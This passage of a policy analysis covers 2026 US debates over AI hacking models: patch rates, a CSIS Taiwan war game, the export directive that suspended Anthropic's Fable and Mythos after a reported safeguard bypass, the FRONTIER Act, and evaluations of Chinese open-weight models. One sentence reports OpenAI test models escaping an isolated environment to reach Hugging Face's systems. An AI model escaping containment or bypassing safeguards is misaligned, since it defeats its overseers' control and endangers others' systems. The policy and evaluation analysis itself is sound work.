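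Real fixing rates may be much lower than those in the example. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, reproduces Anthropic's totals for open-source software on 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws and 97 were known to be patched. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches. Reported flaws without a known patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Dividing the average number of patches per month by the average backlog gives a fixing rate of a little over 3 per cent a month. At that rate, defenders would fix about 15 per cent of the flaws during a five-month lead and about a third during a twelve-month lead.

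This is probably too pessimistic for software as a whole. Anthropic thinks some patches went uncounted, because maintainers don't always announce them, and many of the flaws were new to the people who had to fix them. Companies that search their own code can also move faster than volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

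The difference matters because the example only holds if wider access speeds up fixing. Open-source maintainers who have already asked Anthropic to send fewer reports would just get more of them if another organisation had Mythos. They need people to check the reports and write patches. Anthropic's contractors had assessed 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and found that about 9 per cent weren't real and another 28 per cent were real but less serious. Wider access helps most at companies that maintain important software and have engineers to fix what the model finds, and the House members did give high priority for access to companies that make browsers, phones and network equipment.

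### Defending, denying or building

People who agreed that the lead was short drew three conclusions from it. Latta, Matsui and their colleagues mainly wanted to speed up defense. So did Andrew Garbarino, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, who had watched Anthropic's demonstration in May. In remarks the committee published, he said that Anthropic told Mythos to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty the accounts, and that the model did so and then fixed the flaw. The bank was presumably simulated, though he did not say so. Garbarino concluded that the country could not keep defending itself "at human speed".

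This conclusion depends least on how far behind China is, because fixing a flaw also protects against criminals and against spies who found it without AI. The length of the lead should affect which defences get more effort. With a three-month lead, defenders who fix 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month would close only about half of them. They should put more effort into measures that still work when a flaw is open, such as dividing up networks, requiring a second proof of identity at login and detecting intruders. Cairncross came close to this view when he said that the newest technology was not "the sole fix".

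A second group wanted to deny rivals what they needed to catch up. Michael Kratsios took this position on distillation, and the House Select Committee on China did so on chips and stolen technology. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

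A short lead does make extra time more valuable. In the example with a 20 per cent fixing rate, extending the lead from five months to six allows another 6.6 per cent of the original flaws to be fixed, while extending it from eleven to twelve allows only 1.7 per cent. But denial gains that time only if it blocks the route the rival would have used, and stronger protection for weights would not stop a company that can train its own model.

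Some ways of denying adversaries a model also hinder defenders much more than others. Defenders use the model through an interface and do not need the weights, so securing the weights better barely affects them. Limits on who may use the model can slow defenders considerably, and are worth having only if they lengthen the lead enough to make up for it. The House members were therefore consistent in wanting both secure weights and wider access for vetted defenders.

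McCaul wanted to build faster, calling for "a decisive American lead in the AI race". Garbarino partly agreed, saying "I don't think we should slow down", although he also wanted testing and guardrails. Of the three conclusions, building faster follows least directly from a short lead. A better model will find flaws that Mythos missed, but defenders will still have to patch them. If rivals catch up with it after the same delay, defenders will have no more time to fix the new flaws than they had to fix the old ones. A better model is also a more attractive target for thieves and more useful to anyone who distils it.

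The best reply is that better models can also speed up patching. Many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos to write patches and check new code before release. If that saves enough human work, building models faster could help defenders more than attackers. But defenders benefit only if they get the new model and can install its patches before rivals have something similar, so this reply depends on the first conclusion.

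A common objection is that talk of a race gives companies and governments an excuse to cut corners. James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from Virginia, favoured a permanent dialogue with Beijing instead. DiMolfetta and Robles (2026), in *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*, quoted him as saying that the Chinese Communist Party "doesn’t want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. If he is right, the two governments could work together on at least that danger.

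Someone in McCaul's position could fairly answer that China might cooperate on rogue agents and still use a Mythos-class model to spy on American networks, so dialogue can't replace defence. But this doesn't justify haste. Having a rival three months behind doesn't make an untested American model safer, and the House members' list of emergencies included a powerful American model with poor safeguards.

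The other objection is that nobody knew the lag well enough to base policy on it. Some of the people who warned about it also had something to gain, and AFP noted that critics had accused Anthropic of exaggerating its technology's powers. The uncertainty is mainly an argument against policies with serious drawbacks, such as cutting off many defenders or shortening safety tests, because those make sense only if the lag falls within a particular range. It is a weak argument against patching, which is worthwhile under any estimate.

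### The July war game

On 21 July members of the House Homeland Security and China committees took part in a closed war game about a crisis over Taiwan. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), one purpose was to examine what would happen if China obtained "Mythos-level" AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran the exercise. Legislators from both parties played the US government. An AI agent called Red Kraken played Beijing, drawing on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations.

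The game was set in the summer of 2027 and began with a huge Chinese exercise that in effect quarantined Taiwan. According to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026), players learned that Chinese hackers seemed to be attacking the ports, railways and airports that American forces would need. This resembled a real concern of US officials, who say that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has spent years getting into American infrastructure so that it can cause disruption in a conflict. However, American intelligence agencies had assessed earlier in 2026 that China was not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027.

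Under the rules in CSIS's *Red Kraken*, each side distributed a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight rail. The other five involved newer weaknesses, including stolen credentials, corrupted logistics systems and prompt injection, in which an attacker tricks an AI system into following malicious instructions. A side won a target if it had at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

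In the first of the game's three moves, the Americans spread their defences widely, and Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports, disrupting them for about three to five days. In the second, the Americans protected the main transport hubs, so Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and services that connect shippers with the military. In the third, it attacked undefended AI systems that schedule and route cargo, aiming to corrupt the information that officials would use to make decisions.

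The rules probably explain much of this result. CSIS does not give the number of tokens, but suppose each side had 30. If the defenders put three on every target, an attacker who guesses this can put six on each of five targets and win all five. A concentrated attack will beat an evenly spread defence under these rules whether or not the attacker has advanced AI. The rules, as CSIS describes them, did not depend on how good China's models were, so the game could not show how much more dangerous a Mythos-level model would make China, or how much a longer American lead would help.

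CSIS also claimed that the game showed how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing. This claim is hard to accept because nobody could compare Red Kraken's choices with those of Chinese leaders in the same crisis. AI players can also behave differently from people. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes an earlier Taiwan game in which human players on the American side repeatedly escalated, while an AI team in the same role tried to limit the confrontation.

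A war game is better at revealing what the players overlook. The legislators protected ports and railways but neglected the private companies whose software the military needs to move its equipment, and CSIS sensibly recommended that the government identify them. Such a game can also give officials practice at deciding what to protect first when they can't protect everything. After the game, McCaul called for a decisive lead in AI, but the players had exposed a weakness in commercial logistics, which a better American model would not fix unless someone used it there.

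## The export licence requirement for Fable and Mythos, June 2026 and after

In June 2026, a few weeks before the war game, the Trump administration tried two different ways to control access to the best American models. On 2 June the president signed an order inviting AI companies to show the government their strongest models before release. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to block two models that Anthropic had already released.

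### The executive order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking, and to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

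The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. The framework lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is above the threshold. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

President Biden's order and the Diffusion Rule both used computing power to decide which models to cover. The new order uses measured hacking ability, so it can cover a small, efficient model and leave out a huge one that is bad at hacking. This is closer to what worries officials. But the test is classified, so a developer can't run it and has to ask the government whether its model qualifies. Publishing the test would let developers train their models on it, and its tasks might help attackers.

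The 30-day limit was a compromise. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft the president rejected in May allowed up to 90 days, and that some industry officials wanted 14. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an even earlier draft would have made the review mandatory. If China is only three to five months behind, as McCaul said in July, even 30 days is a long time for other defenders to wait while the agencies test the model.

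Much of the rest of the order is about defence. CISA had 30 days to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The Treasury also had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for flaws, check them and help distribute patches. The 35 House members had asked for something similar in May, though they wanted CISA to lead it.

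The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing a model. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck called voluntary review "the legal ceiling on executive AI review without Congress".

But the clause means only that its own section creates no licensing power. It doesn't limit powers agencies already have under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) pointed out that the clause doesn't address export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

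### A finished but secret framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

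By then a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argued that secrecy favoured the large companies that had read the rules, since the administration had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. These developers most need a review before release, because nobody can recall weights once the public has downloaded them.

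### Eighteen days in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a much smaller group with some of those safeguards removed. If someone found a way past Fable's safeguards, any customer might be able to use abilities that Anthropic had meant only for the smaller group.

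In June someone reported a way past the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the government's account, which David Sacks gave after leaving his White House post. Sacks said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

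Anthropic received the is-informed letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for any foreign national to use Fable or Mythos, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. Within hours, the company switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, but customers had to check whether their software was sending requests to Fable automatically. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which of their staff were foreign nationals in case access came back with conditions.

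The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. Sacks said the bypass allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the demonstration the company reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. Anthropic added that the letter contained no explanation of the security concern and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

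How serious the bypass was depends largely on whether it was narrow, working for particular requests, or universal, unlocking most of what the safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic said government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a universal bypass. It expected someone eventually would, because it did not think any developer could prevent bypasses completely. It therefore also monitored use and kept customer data for 30 days to catch people who bypassed the safeguards.

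The flaws were minor, but this does not show that the bypass was minor, because a tester can demonstrate a serious bypass on a harmless target. Still, the government took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without publishing evidence that the bypass was broad. It also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. This would make sense if only Fable's safeguards had failed, but it is hard to reconcile with a general fear of what such models can do.

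Officials may also have acted out of fear that a group linked to China could gain access to the models and copy their abilities. The Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports* relays this claim from Semafor. The report is unconfirmed, and neither Sacks nor Anthropic mentioned such a group in their accounts published that week.

On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a second letter. Mayer Brown reports that it let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not exempt Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, perhaps because officials trusted a short list of known users more than the safeguards.

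Lutnick lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* gives the same date for the end of the directive. Service returned on 1 July.

### The two legal grounds

Bloomberg published the June letter four days after Anthropic received it. The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR. Under that section, BIS can tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, or be of use in their work.

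The first ground suits a new technology that is not yet on any control list, and an interim control avoids months of rulemaking. But the department had to show that the models were "technology", which the EAR define as information required for the development, production or use of some other item. The letter did not specify that item. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

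The second ground has stronger factual support. Mayer Brown thought that public information about the models' hacking abilities supported the claim of a risk from foreign military intelligence. But section 744.22 concerns particular countries and uses, while the letter required a licence for every foreign person, whether in Canada or China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

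The department had a sensible practical reason for covering everyone. Chinese users had already reached Claude through proxy services and thousands of false accounts, so a ban on users who appear to be in China would stop few who were determined. But a broad rule needs a law that allows it, and section 744.22 is a doubtful basis for treating every foreigner as a military intelligence risk.

Both grounds also require an export. Writing before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein distinguished three things that the department might have meant to control.

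| What would count as the export | Whom the rule would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Customers never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for hacking tools | The letter covered the whole model, whatever it was answering |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign customer and employee | BIS had long said that remote access to software is not an export |

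Rozenshtein thought the model weights fit the export rules best, but warned that controlling them could shut out some of the foreign researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. He also thought some of the models' answers could count as technology, so he called the legal framework "facially plausible". The published letter made that theory harder to use because it named the two models but no particular answers.

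### Remote access as an export

The remaining claim was that using the model is itself an export. BIS had rejected that view of cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. Customers of cloud software send input and receive output while the software stays on the provider's computers, and Fable's customers used the model in the same way. Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

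An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but BIS did so in a letter to one company and left its old opinions on its website. Other companies that sold software to foreigners, especially tools for finding security flaws, could not tell which interpretation applied to them. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that House members did not think BIS already had it.

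The department could have answered that AI models are different because foreign users can distil them. Harvard Law Review anticipated this argument and compared distillation to reverse engineering. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct something like the source code from it.

The comparison between distillation and reverse engineering is good but imperfect. Distillation may be cheaper and more useful, and the object code rule was not written with it in mind. But distillation requires a large number of answers, and nobody could rebuild Fable from the help it gives one foreign customer with a spreadsheet. A rule based on distillation would more naturally target very large volumes of requests or coordinated accounts.

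The EAR's exemption for software that is already widely disseminated also posed a problem for the department's position. If using Fable counts as receiving it, Anthropic had already given it to hundreds of millions of people, and the exemption might apply. Otherwise, there was no export to license. The department could reply that Anthropic had let people use the model without letting them share copies, but that reply closely resembles the reasoning in the old BIS opinions.

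Other legal routes had problems too. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a control under classification 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the regular list, and set technical thresholds that apply to every developer. This would be fairer than singling out one company, but it would not settle whether access to a model is an export. Sanctions law already covers some cloud services, but its exemption for "informational materials" might apply to a model's answers.

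On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in the federal court in Washington to overturn the directive. It argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the statute and that the models were protected informational materials. The department withdrew the directive a week later, which left the court with nothing to block, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits. The department could therefore use the same theory again, and a company that received a similar letter would have no precedent to rely on.

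### Arguments for and against the directive

The main argument for the directive is that it was fast. If a bypass gives anyone a tool for breaking into computers, the government can't wait months for a new rule or years for a law. The executive order gave the government no power to stop a release, and according to Sacks, Anthropic had refused a request to act voluntarily. The letter took effect within hours, and the government could reverse it as soon as the danger passed, as it did.

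The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) described models that could find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help, as Mythos Preview had already done in tests without active defenders.

However, the directive did little to block most of the ways an adversary could replicate the models. It did not make the weights harder to steal or stop anyone from training a model independently. It interrupted distillation and misuse of these two models for 18 days, but anyone who wanted a hacking assistant could still use GPT-5.5. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the ban "irrelevant" because much commercial software has exploitable flaws whether or not foreigners can use Mythos.

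Defenders lost access at the same time. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings behind the directive and thought they showed ordinary defensive work. She said that if national defence was the aim, the government had "scored an own goal against us". A second CEPA commentary also said that the shutdown had hurt defenders and that Chinese competitors were gaining ground.

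The shutdown probably did little direct damage to defence because it was short. If defenders normally fixed 20 per cent of the remaining flaws each month and stopped completely for 18 days, they would have missed the chance to fix about an eighth of those flaws. Anthropic's figures for open-source software suggest a rate of 3 per cent a month, at which they would have missed about 2 per cent. Both estimates are too high because defenders had other models and could keep installing existing patches.

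The shutdown did more harm by making American policy hard to predict. Companies deciding whether to build on a new model now had to consider that it might suddenly become unavailable, and allies began to question their reliance on American models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* noted that the White House had disclaimed mandatory licensing only ten days before it used export controls, which the article called "the fastest and least answerable instrument it had".

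Critics also suspected favouritism. When the president signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that government influence over releases could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in court over its designation as a supply chain risk. After the letter arrived, Hegseth wrote that every day proved he had been right to throw the company out of the Pentagon. This doesn't show that Lutnick acted for political reasons, and the later withdrawal is some evidence that he didn't. But outsiders can't find out, because the letter was secret, went to only one company and was not based on a published standard.

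The two sides were closer on principle than the dispute suggests. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous model, with protections against arbitrary decisions. In its statement, Anthropic repeated its support for such a power under a clear statutory process.

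On the public evidence, the directive was a poor use of a power that the government may sometimes need. A temporary block could be worthwhile if officials had good evidence of a universal bypass and no other model offered the same help. Nothing the government published showed that both conditions held. The directive would be easier to justify if the government had secret evidence that a Chinese group was exploiting the bypass, but it could then have shown that evidence to Anthropic's cleared staff or to a judge.

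### Staged releases

OpenAI avoided a similar confrontation. On 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted Mythos 5's trusted partners, it previewed GPT-5.6 and released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's announcement, which Mayer Brown quotes without naming the company, said it was limiting the release at the government's request. OpenAI called this a "short-term step" towards broader availability in the coming weeks, while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

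This closely followed the executive order, although the framework would not be finished for another five weeks. OpenAI had shown the government its model and told it who would get the model first. OpenAI had agreed to a request, and no statute required it to, so Transformer had overstated the law when it concluded earlier from the Anthropic letter that companies now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. But the request was hard to refuse two weeks after the government had shut down a competitor's best product.

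The possibility of such a letter could also weaken the voluntary system, because a company that shows the government an unfinished model may be giving it the evidence for an export restriction. Large companies may still cooperate because they want government customers and a predictable release date. Smaller ones might decide it is safer not to ask whether their model is above the threshold.

On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, and it planned to open the model to paying customers within days. OpenAI had classed Astra as its first model at the "critical" level of hacking ability under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

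Anthropic had used a similar arrangement for Fable and Mythos, with one version for the public and a less restricted one for vetted users. This gives defenders the strongest abilities without making them available to everyone. But it depends on the public version's safeguards, so a universal bypass of Astra's safeguards would raise the same problem that officials said they had found in Fable.

Staged release doesn't address what happens before a model comes out. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped an environment it thought was isolated and reached Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski argued that regulators were focusing too much on the terms of public release and too little on how developers deploy and contain their models. A 30-day review before release would not have stopped the July incident unless the government also checked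 the test environment.

### The FRONTIER Act

The same week, members of Congress proposed a permanent system. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925 on 23 July, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among the sponsors. In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Erin Houchin, a Republican co-sponsor, cited the OpenAI incident and said both innovation and guardrails were "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries".

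The bill covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists their main duties. They would have to:

- publish information about their models;
- write plans for managing severe risks;
- report safety incidents;
- submit to review by independent verification organisations.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the reviewers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The government would therefore license the auditors of models rather than the models.

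The list of critical safety incidents is the part most relevant to replication, because it includes the theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them. A federal official would then learn of losses that RAND thought the public rarely hears about. The list doesn't include distillation through false accounts or a bypass that has not yet caused harm, so the report about Fable would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident.

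The bill uses the same threshold as the Diffusion Rule, so it has the weakness that DeepSeek exposed, which is that efficient models can fall below it. But developers can calculate in advance whether the bill applies to them, which they cannot do with the NSA's classified test. A law could use both, requiring developers to report based on computing power and selecting models for closer review based on test results.

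Senators were considering a more forceful approach. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on 14 September that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws. The blocking power could give the government a clearer basis for what it tried to do in June. Whether it would also prevent arbitrary decisions would depend on the standard of evidence and how quickly a company could appeal.

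The House bill's treatment of state laws became the main point of dispute. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a new draft that would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). She had not released the full text when Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on the change ten days later.

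*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. It would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The Democrats had won both chambers in the November elections, so she would need fewer Republican votes in January, but the bill would still need President Trump's signature or a veto override.

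## Chinese open-weight models and the measured gap, July to December 2026

While American officials argued over who could use American models, two Chinese companies prepared to give away powerful open-weight models. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in August. Once the companies published the weights, they would no longer control who used the models. Government testers measured how well both models could hack, and the results are the best public evidence of how far behind Chinese developers were.

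### Counting the months

To calculate a capability lag, testers choose a test, find the date on which a leading model first reached a certain score, and count the months until a rival matched it. For a score s,

lag(s) = t_rival(s) − t_leader(s)

where each t is the date on which a model from that side first scored at least s. If no rival has reached the score yet, the testers know only that the lag is longer than the time that has passed.

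The measured gap between Chinese open-weight models and American models depends on the test. CAISI (2026) compared GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released on 16 June, with earlier American models. In hacking, it performed similarly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a lag of about four months. Across all the abilities CAISI tested, it performed similarly to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months.

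UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives another estimate for GLM-5.2, a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from puzzles for technically minded beginners to problems for people with ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on these tasks, but on the institute's cyber ranges it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The institute trusted the ranges less because it had only a few and couldn't tell whether a model that stalled lacked a hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan.

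A test of bug-finding alone gives a much shorter lag. According to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*, researchers found that GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs if they gave it additional prompting. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, warns against confusing bug-finding with exploit development, and GLM-5.2 was far behind at developing exploits.

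An easy test can also hide a lag, because two models that get nearly everything right look equally good. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, it knew of no public exploit benchmark hard enough to measure the model. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared over the following weeks, so nobody could have calculated a meaningful lag in exploit-building before then.

Most estimates of the gap use the dates when companies announce their models, but companies finish models earlier and can use them internally. If Anthropic had finished Mythos Preview two months before announcing it, a rival would be two months further behind than the announcement suggests. The rival also finishes its model before announcing it, which offsets some of the difference. The right date depends on what officials want to know. A Chinese intelligence agency might be able to use a Chinese model as soon as the developer finishes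 it, while most criminals have to wait until the weights are public.

Safeguards also affect the size of the gap. Testing American models with their safeguards switched off makes sense for a government that wants to know whether China can build something as good. But a criminal choosing between models available today has to get past the American model's safeguards. If the Chinese model helps with everything, it may be the better hacking tool for that criminal even though it is less capable. In that case, it is not behind the American model in the danger it poses to victims.

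A gap measured in months doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. At the rate of improvement that UK AISI estimated in February, a model four months ahead of its rival can handle tasks 1.8 times as long. If the leading model's ability jumps suddenly, the difference in ability grows but the gap in months stays the same.

UK AISI also gave each model the same number of tokens, though tokens cost much less with some models than with others. At advertised prices, a full attempt on The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help only if the model sometimes gets past the point where it usually stalls, and V4-Pro did worse in this simulation than Claude Sonnet 4.5,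 which is seven months older. The $85 figure suggests that an attempt with Mythos Preview costs far less than the thousands of dollars its list price implies, perhaps because companies charge less for text that a model rereads.

Epoch AI estimated a gap of about four months for AI capabilities in general, which is at the lower end of the British range for hacking. Just Security's average of about seven months is at the upper end, but it covers the whole period since 2023, so any recent narrowing would barely affect it. UK AISI warned that its own result was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

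### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced its new model, K3, on 16 July and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled access to the model, and updated the assessment on 12 August.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24 per cent | 32 per cent | 76 per cent |
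| ExploitBench tasks on which the model ran arbitrary code | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | – | 1 in 10 | 6 and 7 in 10 for the best models |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reports the 76 per cent average. K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench without taking over a single program because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate steps, such as reproducing a crash or reading memory that should be off limits. Those steps show progress, but an attacker usually needs to take over the program. Zero successes in 41 tasks doesn't prove that K3 could never do so, since a model with a 5 per cent chance on each task would fail all 41 about one time in eight. But K3 was clearly far behind the leading models, which succeeded on about half.

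On the range, one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The average number of steps is better evidence because every attempt contributes to it. K3 averaged 17 steps. In April the same British institute had reported averages of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview, so K3 was slightly ahead of a model from February. K3 was about five months behind if the lag is measured from Opus 4.6, the nearest match, and 3.3 months behind if it is measured from Mythos Preview, the first model to average at least 17 steps. The one-step difference between K3 and Opus 4.6 could easily be chance, but it changes the estimated lag by almost two months.

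K3 was more than three months behind Mythos Preview at building complete exploits, but its results don't show the exact gap. Mythos Preview could already exploit many of the ExploitBench flaws to run arbitrary code when Anthropic announced it in April, and K3 could not do so with any of them in July.

CAISI also puts models on a single scale of hacking ability. Its method, similar to one used in educational testing, estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A lead of d points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10^(d/400), so if one model solves half of a set of tasks, a model 200 points ahead should solve about 76 per cent of them. CAISI normally bases a model's score on many kinds of task, but K3's came from ExploitBench alone because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests CAISI could run. K3's score is therefore less certain than the others',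 as Woodward and Rogoyski also pointed out.

The joint assessment may slightly understate what K3 could do. UK AISI said it had not adapted its set-up to get the best out of each model when it tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, and K3 had the same limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on the range. A developer or a determined attacker would have more time to learn how to use the model well.

K3 was still a large advance for Moonshot. When CAISI tested the company's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, it found only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, especially in hacking. Eight months later, K3 took over a simulated corporate network that no model had taken over before April. The network had no active defenders, and four publicly released closed models had also done so by then. Unlike those models, K3 was to be available for anyone to download, and Forkast reports that Moonshot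 published the weights on 27 July, as promised.

### The charge against Moonshot

By then the Trump administration had accused Moonshot of copying an American model. On 21 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese laboratories that had built their models on "theft", and said the government was "finding watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones. The next day Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had built a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable while evading detection. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) recounts both statements.

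Neither official appears to have published the evidence behind his statement, and Moonshot does not appear to have replied publicly in detail. Anthropic had at least given figures and explained its attribution when it accused Moonshot in February.

It is also unclear what Bessent meant by watermarks. Strictly speaking, a watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer builds into a model's choice of words to recognise the text later. People also use the word loosely for other giveaways, such as the name "Claude" in a Chinese model's description of itself. Either could get into a model without fraud, because developers train on text from the web and a great deal of it comes from American models. A watermark would show that a model had been trained on American models' outputs, but not who collected them or whether the collectors used false accounts. Evidence of the platform Kratsios described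 would be much stronger.

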